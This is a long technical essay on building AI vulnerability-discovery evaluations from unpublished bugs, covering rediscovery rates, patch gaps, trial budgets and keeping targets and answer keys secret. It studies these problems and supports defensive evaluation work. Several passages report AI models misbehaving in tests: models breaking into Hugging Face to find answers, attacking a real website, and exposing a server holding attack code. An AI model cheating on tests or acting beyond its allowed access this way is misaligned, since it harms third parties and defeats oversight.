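In the summer of 2025, Google published the first 20 vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep agent. They affected software including a multimedia framework, printer filters and the Redis database, and their impact ratings ranged from low to high, according to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*. A Google spokesperson quoted by Dataconomy (2025) said the agent found and reproduced each one itself, though a human expert reviewed the reports before they went out. Irregular counted more than 70 vulnerabilities on the project's public issue tracker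 by about November 2025.

The tracker is a convenient source of N-day tasks, but its total is not a good measure of Big Sleep's ability. It lists only bugs that Google has disclosed, though Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* separately lists products with reported but unfixed bugs. Google promises public documentation only for Chrome bugs that reach the stable version, so bugs that Big Sleep stops earlier may never appear in the tracker. The tracker also omits failed searches.

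Chrome's own totals are even harder to attribute. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. Big Sleep's share can't be worked out from that total, because by then the Chrome team had built another bug-finding agent, which uses Gemini and other models, and outside researchers were sending in far more reports.

### From old Firefox bugs to new ones

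Anthropic's work on Firefox began as an attempt to build a harder benchmark. By late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 could solve nearly all of *CyberGym*, so the company collected published Firefox vulnerabilities and asked its next model, Opus 4.6, to find them in old versions of the browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model reproduced a high percentage of them. The company could not tell how much the model was remembering, so it moved on to the current version of Firefox.

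The order makes sense, because the old bugs served as positive controls for the search that followed.

The search started with Firefox's JavaScript engine. After 20 minutes, the model reported a use-after-free bug, and three Anthropic researchers checked it in turn. By the time they submitted it, the model had produced 50 more distinct inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then told the team to send everything in bulk without checking each crash first. In a timed trial, the organisers should stop the participants' clock when a report arrives, so that the result doesn't depend on how quickly someone can check it.

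Over two weeks the team scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 reports. All 112 described real bugs, but only 22 were vulnerabilities, and Mozilla rated 14 of those as high severity. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) also gives 22, out of more than 100 fixed bugs. A scoring program that counted every confirmed crash as a vulnerability would have overstated the number of vulnerabilities fivefold.

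Counting CVE numbers, the public identifiers for vulnerabilities, can undercount bugs. Mozilla groups the bugs that it finds internally, and in Firefox 150 it listed 316 of them under three numbers. Evaluators should count separate root causes instead. They should also interpret severity labels carefully. Of the 271 bugs that Mozilla attributed to Mythos Preview in Firefox 150, it rated 180 as high, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It usually bases a high rating on the type of crash, without building an exploit, and says that one such bug is rarely enough to take over the browser.

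Both the model and the software around it improved before the Mythos Preview search. After Anthropic's first reports, Mozilla built its own harness, the software that gives an agent its instructions and tools, and ran it on many machines at once. Mozilla credits both improvements for its results. It also says that a new model is easy to swap into the finished system, so an evaluator with a similar system could run the old and new models on the same version of Firefox with the same budget.

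Mozilla's logs also help explain some of the failures. The models repeatedly tried a method of escaping the sandbox that outside researchers had used, but Mozilla had since changed the browser's design to block it. A score of zero alone would not have distinguished these attempts from ones with no plausible approach. Evaluators who keep full logs can ask the software's developers which attempts came close and what stopped them.

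Anthropic later reused its finds as known-answer tasks for exploitation. It gave Opus 4.6 the bugs and asked it to build attacks that could read and write a file on the target machine. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Both successes were on a test version of the browser without its sandbox. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview on the JavaScript engine bugs, which Mozilla had fixed by then, and counted 181 working exploits.

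### What a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost

Carlini and colleagues also searched OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found a 27-year-old bug. It lets an outsider crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary network connections. When an incoming message listed a range of data that had arrived, the system checked the end of the range but not the start. If the start was far enough from the real data, a comparison overflowed and the system treated one number as both too low and too high.

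Finding the bug took about 1,000 runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the bug cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew in advance which run would succeed.

The table shows what this implies for smaller budgets if each run costs $20 and has an independent 0.1% chance of finding the bug.

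| Runs | Cost | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $200 | 1% |
| 100 | $2,000 | 10% |
| 1,000 | $20,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | $60,000 | 95% |

A trial that allowed ten runs would almost certainly have missed the bug, and its organisers might have concluded that the model could not find it. The 0.1% success rate is very uncertain because it is based on one success. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 40,000 to one in 180.

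The runs were not really interchangeable either, because the agents worked on different files. If only five of the 1,000 runs started with the right file and one of those succeeded, the chance of success on that file would be about 20%, and ten runs on it would find the bug 89% of the time. Naming the file would therefore reduce the cost of a probable success from tens of thousands of dollars to $200. A known-answer task that names the file measures whether a model can recognise a bug in a given file, which is only part of searching an operating system for one.

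A larger budget doesn't guarantee success. Mythos Preview scanned the Linux kernel several thousand times and found many bugs that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not turn any of them into a working remote attack. Evaluators should fix the budget before the trial and report how the number of finds grows with the number of runs. If that number is still rising at the end, the budget was too small to show what the model can do. Ideally, they should record runs and tokens as well as dollars, because prices change.

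In an uplift trial, a fair budget for the people without AI is harder to set. At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, $20,000 would pay for about 133 hours of an expert's time. One working day per participant would be far less than that, and the AI group would have time for only a few of the thousand runs unless they could launch many agents at once. The result would apply to a person using an assistant for a day and would probably understate what a well-funded attacker could do.

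### Bugs found while building tests

Evaluators can find unpublished bugs even when they aren't looking for them. Irregular found three by accident while adding more realistic software to its tests. Two were in Soft Serve. One let an attacker hide commands to a user's terminal in text that looked ordinary, and the other let an attacker make the server send requests on their behalf. The third was a use-after-free in QuickJS. Irregular reported all three, and the maintainers fixed them. Team Atlanta similarly found a crash in SQLite during a contest that scored its finalists on planted bugs.

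Any test on real code can therefore turn into an open search for bugs, even if its designers didn't intend one. Before the first run, the evaluators need to know whom to contact at each project and who will examine reports that don't match the answer key. An automatic memory check would not be enough to assess those reports, because it could have caught the QuickJS bug but neither of the two in Soft Serve.

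## How long an unpublished bug stays unknown

A bug that an evaluator holds back for testing stays unknown only until someone publishes it, a fix becomes visible, someone else finds it, or people learn from a rumour roughly where to look.

Publication and visible fixes damage a test most directly, because they can lead to contamination. A rediscovery does not expose the bug if the other finder also reports it privately, but that finder may be a researcher about to publish or an attacker who will never report it. An evaluator who hears of a duplicate should therefore assume that the task will soon be unusable.

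Even before AI agents, experienced exploit developers could find a bug after hearing only a hint that it existed in a particular library, according to Ablon and Bogart (2017) in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. Agents have made this much easier. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml compiler, tried it in August 2026 on a flaw in an OCaml project. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes him as saying that his agents could find the flaw from a rough idea of what it was, so he could have exploited it well before the public patch. When Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Willison (2026) in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough to find a security exploit these days*. An evaluator who announced a trial on an unpublished flaw in a named program's login code would be giving out the same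 kind of hint.

### Two estimates from 2017

Two studies published in 2017 tried to measure how often people rediscover each other's bugs, and their answers were far apart.

Ablon and Bogart, at the research institute RAND, obtained the records of a private group that had built more than 200 zero-day exploits between 2002 and 2016. They checked which of the underlying bugs outsiders had since made public. An owner who removed the publicly known bugs once a year would have lost a median of 5.76% of the stock each time, and one who removed them every 90 days would have lost 0.87%. Over the whole 14 years, outsiders found and disclosed about 40% of the bugs.

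In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) looked at 2,679 bugs in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, nearly all of high or critical severity. They counted a bug as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it, which was true of 340 bugs, or 12.7%. The rate was 3.5% for OpenSSL, 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. Most duplicates came early. Within three months of the original report, someone else had reported 9.5% of the Chrome bugs and 20.2% of the Android bugs.

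The studies measured overlap between different kinds of finders. Herr and colleagues counted bugs that two parties had each reported to the vendor, while Ablon and Bogart counted bugs that a secretive team had found and the public later found too. The secretive team wanted bugs useful for attacks, and may have used different methods from people who report bugs for credit or money.

The choice of statistic also widened the gap. Ablon and Bogart's short-period figures are medians, and in many short periods no bug died. Their 30-day median was zero, which doesn't mean that bugs never die within a month. They also estimated an average life of 6.9 years from 127 exploits with usable dates, using a model in which bugs die at a constant rate. At that rate, 13.5% of a stock would die in a year, more than twice the 5.76% that people usually quote from the study.

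The figures from Herr and colleagues are probably too low, because the count stops when the vendor publishes a fix. Someone at OpenSSL told them that a fix could come out in as little as seven days, which leaves hardly any time for anyone else to report the same bug. Project records also miss some duplicates. Two teams found the OpenSSL flaw Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL's list credits only one. However, a few reporters may have submitted the same bug under several names, which would push the figures up.

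People in the trade doubted the RAND figures at the time. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown of Exodus put the average life closer to one year, with a range of one month to three years. Exodus had supplied a Firefox zero-day to a law-enforcement customer.

*Taking Stock* is the better guide for bugs from a bounty queue, and the RAND data for bugs from a researcher's private collection, because each study covers similar bugs. Both studies describe a period when people searched for bugs using fuzzers and manual inspection.

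### Duplicate reports in 2026

The first rough evidence of how AI has changed these rates came in April 2026, from a discussion on oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software. Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, described in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* a seemingly endless flood of reports from people using language models. Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone could find a bug that a language model had found, and to stop working on such bugs under embargo.

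Several maintainers answered with similar experiences. Clemens Lang of Red Hat, a company that sells a version of Linux, had seen independent groups using language models report the same bug while it was still under embargo. Greg KH (2026), a senior Linux kernel developer, said that the kernel team received duplicates within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing program Samba, estimated that people report "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs more than once.

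That third is the only number in these replies, and it is rough. Bagnall did not say how many bugs it covers or how long the duplicates took to arrive. Bagnall also said that each invalid report seemed to be invalid in its own way. If that is true elsewhere, a duplicate suggests both that the report is correct and that the bug will not stay secret for long.

In May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds complained that AI reports had made the kernel's private security list almost unmanageable. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes him as blaming "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". Tarreau (2026) drafted new kernel documentation that lists the kinds of bug that need no private handling and sets minimum requirements for AI-assisted reports. According to the documentation, when one researcher finds a bug with AI, others tend to find it at about the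 same time, often on the same day.

According to GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great but they're making the security list almost entirely unmanageable* (2026), Torvalds argued that a private list makes the duplication worse because reporters cannot see what others have already sent. This affects estimates of rediscovery based on duplicate reports. On a public list, the next finder would see the existing report and probably send nothing, so the number of duplicates would fall even if just as many people were finding the bug.

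ROI AI (2026), a company writing from its sales address, said it had seen little evidence of duplicates. It had sent about a dozen reports to one large project, later named as OpenStack, and nobody had called any of them invalid or a duplicate. If each report had a one-in-three chance of being a duplicate, the chance of seeing none in 12 would be under 1%. At the 12.7% rate that Herr and colleagues found, it would be about 20%. Twelve reports without a duplicate would therefore be evidence that OpenStack's rate was lower than Samba's.

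However, the company had merely received no complaints, which is weaker evidence than a confirmation. Bachmeyer (2026) pointed out that many maintainers no longer answer bad AI-written reports. A project also has little reason to tell the first reporter of a bug when other people report it later. The maintainers' account of duplicates deserves more weight because they could see the whole queue, while ROI AI could see only its own reports. But that account comes from a few busy projects, and a little-used program may attract no duplicates for months.

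Torvalds's explanation, that people are using the same tools, also means the new figures apply only to bugs that current AI models can find. A bug that a person found and several models missed may stay unknown to others for about as long as it would have in 2017.

### How many of twelve tasks would survive

A simple model shows what these rates would mean for a trial. Let *S*(*t*) be the chance that nobody else has found a bug *t* days after the evaluator obtained it, and let *h* be the hazard, the rate at which others find the remaining bugs each day. If *h* stays constant, then:

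*S*(*t*) = exp(−*ht*)

If other people find a third of the bugs within 90 days, two thirds are left, so exp(−90*h*) = 2/3, and *h* is ln(1.5)/90, or about 0.0045 a day. After 150 days, *S* is exp(−0.0045 × 150), or 0.51, so an evaluator who started with 12 tasks would expect to have about six left. At RAND's 5.7% a year, *h* is only 0.00016, and nearly all 12 bugs would still be unknown.

The inputs in the table are illustrative. The 90 days in the last row is an assumption, because Bagnall gave no period for Samba's third.

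| Assumed rate of rediscovery | *h* per day | Left after 30 days | After 90 days | After 150 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year (RAND's yearly median) | 0.00016 | 11.9 | 11.8 | 11.7 |
| Average life of 6.9 years (RAND's model) | 0.0004 | 11.9 | 11.6 | 11.3 |
| 9.5% in three months (Chrome, 2009–2017) | 0.0011 | 11.6 | 10.9 | 10.2 |
| 20.2% in three months (Android, 2015–2016) | 0.0025 | 11.1 | 9.6 | 8.2 |
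| A third in 90 days (Samba's share, assumed period) | 0.0045 | 10.5 | 8.0 | 6.1 |

The table's figures are averages. If each bug's outcome is independent of the others, the actual number left in the bottom right-hand cell would be between three and nine about 96% of the time. The table also leaves out fixes and publication, which would remove more tasks. Most finders now set disclosure deadlines of 90 days or less, so the 150-day column applies mainly to bugs that nobody has reported.

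If a trial mixes bugs from different sources, the mix can change during the trial as some bugs become known. For example, if an AI model found six of the 12 bugs and those followed the last row, while people found the other six and those followed the Chrome row, about eight would still be unknown after 150 days, three of them found by the AI model and five by people.

The model's weakest assumption is that *h* is constant. The release of a stronger model can raise *h* suddenly, because thousands of people then start searching the same code with a better tool. When *h* changes, the exponent becomes minus the sum of the daily hazards up to day *t*. Suppose *h* is 0.0045 for 60 days and then doubles to 0.009. The sum over 150 days is 0.0045 × 60 + 0.009 × 90, or 1.08, and exp(−1.08) is 0.34. About four of the 12 tasks would survive instead of six. The losses would also tend to happen together,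 since one release affects all the tasks, so the range of likely outcomes would be wider than the range calculated for independent bugs.

Developers know that a release can have this effect. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 Zhipu AI (Z.ai) said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can run it without the developer's supervision.

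If only the best closed model can find a bug, the chance of someone else finding it may jump twice, first when that model goes on sale and again when an open model catches up. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the model under test is about to go on sale, the bugs it finds are the ones others are most likely to find soon afterwards, so the maintainers should learn of them before the launch.

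The hazard can also fall over time, because people tend to find the easy bugs first. In *Taking Stock*, people had rediscovered 13.9% of the Android bugs by one month, 20.2% by three months and only 21.9% by a year. A constant *h* fitted to the three-month figure would predict 60% by a year. Some of this levelling off is an artefact, because rediscoveries stopped being counted once a bug was fixed, as many were. But some of it is probably real, so the tasks left late in a long trial are harder on average than those already removed.

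### When a fix gives the bug away

Rediscovering a bug takes luck or effort, but a visible fix lets anyone see where the flaw is. This can quickly spoil a test, as in the FrontierCyber run that started from a 55-minute-old fix. GPT-5.6 Sol had to break out of a sandboxed runtime, a program that runs other people's code inside a restricted space. Irregular reports that the model looked through the runtime's public source code, found the new fix and identified it as a possible fix for a security hole still open in the installed version. It then built a chain of attack steps and captured the flag five hours after developers merged the fix. The next release gave users the repaired version four days later.

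Irregular calls this an "ε-day", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. The label suits a case between a zero-day and an ordinary N-day, but the result shows little about whether the model can discover bugs on its own. If the run had begun an hour earlier, the fix would not have been available at the start. The evaluators would not have learned of the fix from published advisories. They would have had to check the project's code right up to the start of the run, or give the model a copy of the project's history that ended with the installed version.

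Anthropic has measured how fast models can use a patch to identify the bug it fixes. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) took 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and removed the developers' own tests, which might have shown how to trigger the bugs. Each model received the changed lines of code, the name of the component and the severity rating, but no advisory. Claude Mythos Preview produced its first working proof of concept in about 12 minutes and had 13 within 40 minutes. It eventually triggered 14 of the 18 bugs and turned eight of them into full exploits.

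The patches reached Firefox users a median of 19 days after they appeared in public code. People used to need much of that time to work out an attack. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 published vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit.

Closed code can keep an unpublished bug usable as a test item, but only until the day the update ships. In the same study, the models compared old and new versions of the Windows kernel without its source code. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of 21 bugs within six hours, at a total cost of about $2,200. The comparison could not have begun before Microsoft released the updates, whereas Firefox's fixes were in public code for weeks before the release.

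Mozilla has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly updates, but fixes still become public before users receive them. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry tested GLM-5.3 at Epoch AI on the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, the model saw only what was public on the release date, including fixes that Mozilla had written but not yet shipped. It had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions within the 48-hour limit, at a cost of about $1,000 each, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

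Besides the unshipped fixes, attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox needed a separate, unpublished bug to get past the browser's other defences. Epoch AI reported this bug to Mozilla, which fixed it in the release of 27 October. The team spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, much of it on setting up the tests. The result shows that the patch gap is dangerous for Firefox, but the team, though skilled, could not exploit it in Chrome with this model after spending a similar sum.

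Attackers also seem to be watching public code. Madhavapeddy, whom Willison quotes, reported that his website began receiving suspicious requests within about ten minutes of a fix for an OCaml project appearing for discussion. The requests were disguised attempts to reach files outside the folder a web server is supposed to stay in. Automated scanners send such requests constantly, so the timing suggests a link but doesn't prove one. Madhavapeddy had thought it reasonable to take a few days over a fix and a week or two over a release.

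Attackers notice that a bug has become public before public databases record it. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, says that GitHub used to assign a CVE number in two or three days but now takes three to four weeks, so he publishes fixes before the number arrives. An evaluator who checked only for CVE numbers could keep testing with a bug for most of a month after rclone's release notes had described it.

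### Whether testing with an unfixed bug harms users

People disagree about whether it is ever right to hold an unfixed bug for testing. Some argue that an experiment does not justify the delay, because every extra day leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds the bug. Others argue that a test run within an existing embargo adds no delay, because the vendor would have kept the bug private during that time anyway.

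Both can be right, because they describe different bugs. If the vendor has the report and is working on a fix, a test need not delay it. If the evaluator has a bug that nobody has reported, keeping it secret for the test prevents the vendor from starting work.

The risk of an added delay depends on the rediscovery rate. Suppose an evaluator holds 12 unreported bugs for an extra 30 days. At the RAND rate of 5.7% a year, other people would find 0.06 of them on average in that time. At the Samba rate of a third in 90 days, they would find 1.5. If one finder in ten were an attacker, a figure invented for this example, the chance that at least one attacker found a bug during the delay would be about 0.6% at the RAND rate, which looks almost harmless, but about 14% at the Samba rate, which is hard to defend.

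Even these figures understate the harm, because they leave out attackers who knew about a bug before the delay began, as some did with the SQLite flaw of 2025.

Ablon and Bogart set out a similar argument about governments that keep bugs for spying. If bugs are so plentiful that another can always be found, fixing one protects users only a little. If bugs are very hard to find, nobody else is likely to find the one a government has kept. Either way, a low rate of rediscovery supports keeping it. They also give the opposing argument, that the consequences could be severe if an adversary has the same bug, so a government should keep one only if it is confident that no one else will find it. In 2026, few evaluators could claim that confidence about a bug found by AI. Evaluators also have less need than a spy agency to keep a bug secret, since they can usually run the test on one that is already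 under embargo.

Even a test that never delays the fix adds some risk, because every extra person or computer that has details of the bug could leak it. Bachmeyer notes that private handling has its own drawbacks, which can delay a patch. Answering an evaluator's questions also takes a maintainer's time away from repair work, though an evaluator who supplies a tested fix could more than make up for that.

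High rediscovery rates also weaken the case for embargoes. Bachmeyer argues that maintainers should treat a bug found with a public language model as already known and fix it in the open, because they cannot tell who else has run the same search. Tarreau (2026) wrote in the same discussion that he was increasingly doing this. If many projects do the same, the bugs still under embargo will mostly be ones that AI models cannot easily find.

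ROI AI called publishing bug reports careless, saying it puts maintainers under time pressure and helps attackers. It later objected that OpenStack had made public a serious bug ROI AI had reported, and said it would not have sent the report if it had known this would happen. If other finders feel the same, making reports public will leave some bugs unreported and therefore unfixed.

Bagnall gave a better reason for keeping some secrecy. Language models can turn a patch into an attack, so it has become more important for everyone who ships the affected code to release the fix at the same time. How much this matters depends on the software. Bagnall contrasted OpenStack, where some engineers seem to spend all their time planning upgrades, with desktop programs that update themselves.

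Ament and colleagues advise developers to avoid a patch gap by keeping a finished fix private until they are ready to ship it. Testing during that private period would probably do users very little harm, because the vendor has already fixed the bug, the fix isn't visible in the public code, and the release date is set. An evaluator who had built the task in advance could run the test then without delaying anyone, although the period might last only a few days.

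## Keeping targets and answers secret during a trial

A trial can leak the bug itself, the name of the program that contains it, or just the fact that a program has a bug. Leaking the bug itself is the most dangerous, but a rumour can be enough for someone with a good AI agent to find the bug, as Madhavapeddy found. The table covers a known-answer task from the first report to the published results.

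| Who or what holds the secret | What can leak | What limits the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | The bug and a working attack | Consent and prompt payment, though the evaluator cannot enforce silence |
| Vendor | The bug, or a fix in public code | A short list of staff with access, and a private fix |
| Task builder | Clues in leftover files | A second person who searches the finished task |
| Storage | Everything, including the answer key | Encryption, and separate machines for tasks and answers |
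| Participant | The target's name and any bug found | A signed agreement, the evaluator's own computers and a short trial |
| Model provider | The code, the prompts and the model's findings | A contract covering logs, or a model on the evaluator's own machines |
| Grader | The answer key | An automatic check that needs no key, or graders who sign the same agreement |
| Publication | Names or details that users are not yet safe from | Review by the vendor, and a date after the fix |

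### How much a target's name gives away

Knowing which program contains a bug makes the bug much cheaper to find. Anthropic spent just under $20,000 searching OpenBSD. At that price, searching a thousand programs would cost almost $20 million, but someone who knew which one had the bug would only need to search that program.

Knowing that a bug exists also tells a searcher not to give up. Suppose half of all programs of some type contain a bug, and each hour of searching has a 10% chance of finding it if it is there. After 20 hours without success, the chance that this program has a bug has fallen from 50% to about 11%:

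0.5 × 0.9²⁰ / (0.5 × 0.9²⁰ + 0.5) = 0.11

Most people would move on to another program. Someone who knew there was a bug would have a 65% chance of finding it in the next ten hours.

Google has published names of this kind since July 2025. Under a trial policy that Willis (2025) announced, about a week after reporting a bug, Project Zero and Big Sleep reveal the vendor that received the report, the affected product and the deadline. The notices are meant to alert companies that build the affected code into their own products and are often slow to pick up fixes. Willis argues that the notices don't help attackers, because they contain no technical details. Google Project Zero (2019) also argues that all complex software has vulnerabilities, so an attacker learns nothing useful from hearing that someone reported one in Android's media server.

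That is reasonable for a product as large as Windows, but some of the names on the list are much more specific. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero listed two unfixed bugs each in libhevc, openh264 and libgav1, all video libraries with public source code. An agent could search any of them with far less effort than an operating system. The number of entries could also help an agent decide where to search. Project Zero reported 14 bugs in Apple's image codecs on 25 August alone, which suggests that those codecs are a good place to look for more.

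Naming the project can also help people spot the fix. In July 2025 a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, pointed out that a small, stable project may make fewer than ten changes in 90 days that could be security fixes. Anyone who knows that a fix is due can check them all. FreeType, a library for drawing fonts, fixed four bugs on Project Zero's 2026 list within four days of each report. If a notice had come out a week after each report, readers could have searched for the fix among changes FreeType had already made.

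The notices may not continue in this form. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* dates the team's new disclosure policy to 13 November, ten days after that update of the list. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) describes the special cases the policy drops but mentions no change to the notices. If the notices continue, a bug from Project Zero or Big Sleep will stay unannounced for about a week. Even the fast case in the earlier table needs eight days of preparation, so the product's name would be public before the trial began.

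Evaluators can at least avoid revealing the target early. For example, they can invite people with experience in network software written in C, but not name the program until the session starts.

### Leaks by people who had permission to know

Google Project Zero restricts unpublished bug reports to its own team and a few engineers who work with it part-time. It normally refuses to share them even with organisations that the bugs affect. It says that sharing under embargo had increased the risk of leaks and slowed the release of patches.

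Microsoft has had similar trouble with its Active Protections Program (MAPP), which gives security companies early details of flaws so that they can prepare defences. In 2012 Microsoft expelled one member, Hangzhou DPTech, after finding that it had broken its non-disclosure agreement (Wee, *MAPP Update*, 2012). TechCentral's *Microsoft may revamp bug disclosures after suspected leak* (2021) describes a later suspected leak, before a large attack on users of Microsoft's Exchange email software. The programme had 81 participants at the time.

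A third case followed in July 2025, when attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* quotes Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro, who said that MAPP members had received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Childs thought someone in the programme had most likely used the notices to build the attacks. That is an inference from the timing and the Chinese origin of most of the attack traffic. The attackers could also have found the flaws themselves.

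Microsoft investigated and then restricted the programme. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that the limits apply to members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) reports that those members now get a general written description instead of proof-of-concept code. An evaluator can likewise give staff only the information their jobs require, withholding the exploit from the person who installs the software and all technical details from the person who books the rooms.

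The more people who know about a bug, the more likely it is to leak, even if each of them is reliable. If each person has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, a figure invented for this example, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five people, 33% with 40, and 56% with 81. If a trial has 12 targets and each of the 40 participants works on only three of them, about ten people see each bug and the chance falls to just under 10% per bug. However, the evaluator then gets only a quarter as many results for each target.

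Participants should sign an agreement before they learn the names of the targets. It should forbid them from taking away code or notes, discussing the targets, or reporting or selling a find on their own. It should also state who will report their finds to the vendor, who gets the credit and any bounty, and when they may talk about the work. A participant who finds a valuable bug and gets neither money nor credit for it has a good reason to break the agreement. No agreement can release someone from a legal duty to report to a government, so the evaluator has to ask about such duties first. Early participants could also talk to later ones, which is a reason to hold all sessions within a few days.

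An evaluator has less control over the person who reported the bug. In May 2026 a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse, who seemed to have a grievance against Microsoft, had just published attacks on six flaws without warning the company, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft hits out over irresponsible vulnerability disclosure*. A reporter who suspects that a trial is delaying a fix or a payment could also publish without warning. The evaluator should tell the reporter the timetable and keep to it.

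The evaluator should also ask the vendor and the finder who else has the report, and ask again during the trial because more people may receive it. For example, Anthropic aims to pass a report to an outside coordinator if the maintainer does not answer its first message. Under the new policy, this will happen after 15 days instead of 30, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026).

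One leak can also end the embargo for everyone. Under its new policy, Project Zero may publish its own details once somebody else has published theirs. Before the trial starts, the evaluator and the vendor should agree on whom to call if there is a leak, and the evaluator should have a tested fix ready to hand over.

### Where to keep the answers

Task builders can leave answers in a test without noticing. Many tests run in containers, which are packaged copies of a program and everything it needs. Builders assemble a container in layers, and a file they delete in a later layer may still be in an earlier one. It is safer to build the final version from scratch, without copying the exploit into it, and then ask a colleague to look for clues such as a test file named after the bug.

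The patched copies used for scoring are as sensitive as the exploit, because comparing one with the vulnerable version reveals the bug. The copies should stay on a separate machine that receives each submission, runs it and sends back only the result.

Doan and Anderson reported in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that OpenAI models being tested on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026 to look for solutions. Answer keys should be kept where the system being tested cannot reach them.

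The evaluator can store the answers on an encrypted drive in a locked cabinet. A password-protected folder on the trial network is not secure enough. If a scoring machine must be online during the session, the evaluator can limit it to the checks for that day's targets.

### Offline environments

Cutting the internet connection stops an agent from looking up answers or sending the secret out. Carlini and colleagues ran each search in a container with no access to the internet or other systems, and did their work on closed-source programs entirely offline.

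Evaluators have to check that the isolation works. In August, OpenAI (2026) described tests by Irregular in which the models were supposed to be offline and were told so. A configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet, and in one test a model attacked a real website whose address happened to match the name of a fictional target. Before each session, someone should try to reach several outside addresses from the test machine and confirm that every attempt fails.

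The UK AI Security Institute had a different problem, because it had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made a server in the test environment reachable from the public internet while the server held attack code for a known vulnerability. There is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server, but with an unpublished bug, the same action could have put a working zero-day exploit online. The evaluation started on 25 July, and monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. The institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, but three days is enough time to copy a file of a few kilobytes.

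A closed model runs on its provider's computers, so a test machine that uses one cannot be fully offline. ZeroPath sends this traffic through a proxy, a relay that passes on requests only to approved addresses. The proxy doesn't block tools that run on the provider's computers. If web search is switched on there, the model can search the internet without the test machine connecting to any other address, and its search terms may describe the bug. The evaluator has to switch off such tools in the account settings and check the first few transcripts for signs that the model used them.

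In an uplift trial, people without AI would also lose access to their usual websites. The organisers can give both groups local copies of the documentation, the language manuals and the standard tools.

### What the model provider keeps

With a closed model, the provider receives everything in the transcript, including any working exploit. Many providers store requests for a limited time to detect misuse, and some offer business customers the option of having nothing stored. The terms differ between products and change often, so the evaluator needs them in writing for the exact service the trial will use.

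A provider's promise to store nothing may not cover requests that its misuse filter flags, and such filters are designed to catch requests to break into a server. The provider might then keep the most sensitive transcripts and have its staff read them. The evaluator should ask the provider to lift the exception or to name the people who will see flagged transcripts. The organisers should also supply the accounts that participants use, because a personal account may allow the provider to train on conversations and may keep a history that the participant can open at home.

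Keeping transcripts out of later training matters less when the embargo is short. With a 30-day deadline, the advisory will usually be on the web before the provider could release a model trained on the transcripts. Theft and careless staff are greater risks during those 30 days. Training becomes a serious concern if the evaluator wants to test several generations of models on the same bug.

To help keep the tasks out of training data, the evaluator can put a canary string, a long random marker, in every task file. The developer can then search its training data for the marker and remove any document that contains it. This search would miss a transcript that discusses the bug without quoting the marker, so the evaluator still needs a contract that bars the developer from training on material from the trial.

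Evaluators can avoid sending data to a provider by running an open-weight model on their own machines. This is not possible when the model on trial is closed, but an open-weight model may still work as the grader, because checking a report against a known answer is much easier than finding the bug. Local grading also protects the answer key, which an AI grader needs and which reveals more than most transcripts. An automatic check like ZeroPath's needs no answer key.

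When a developer tests its own model, the transcripts stay within the company, but the people who assemble the model's training data work there too. The developer should store the transcripts where those people can't access them until the bug is public.

### Decoy targets and uninformed staff

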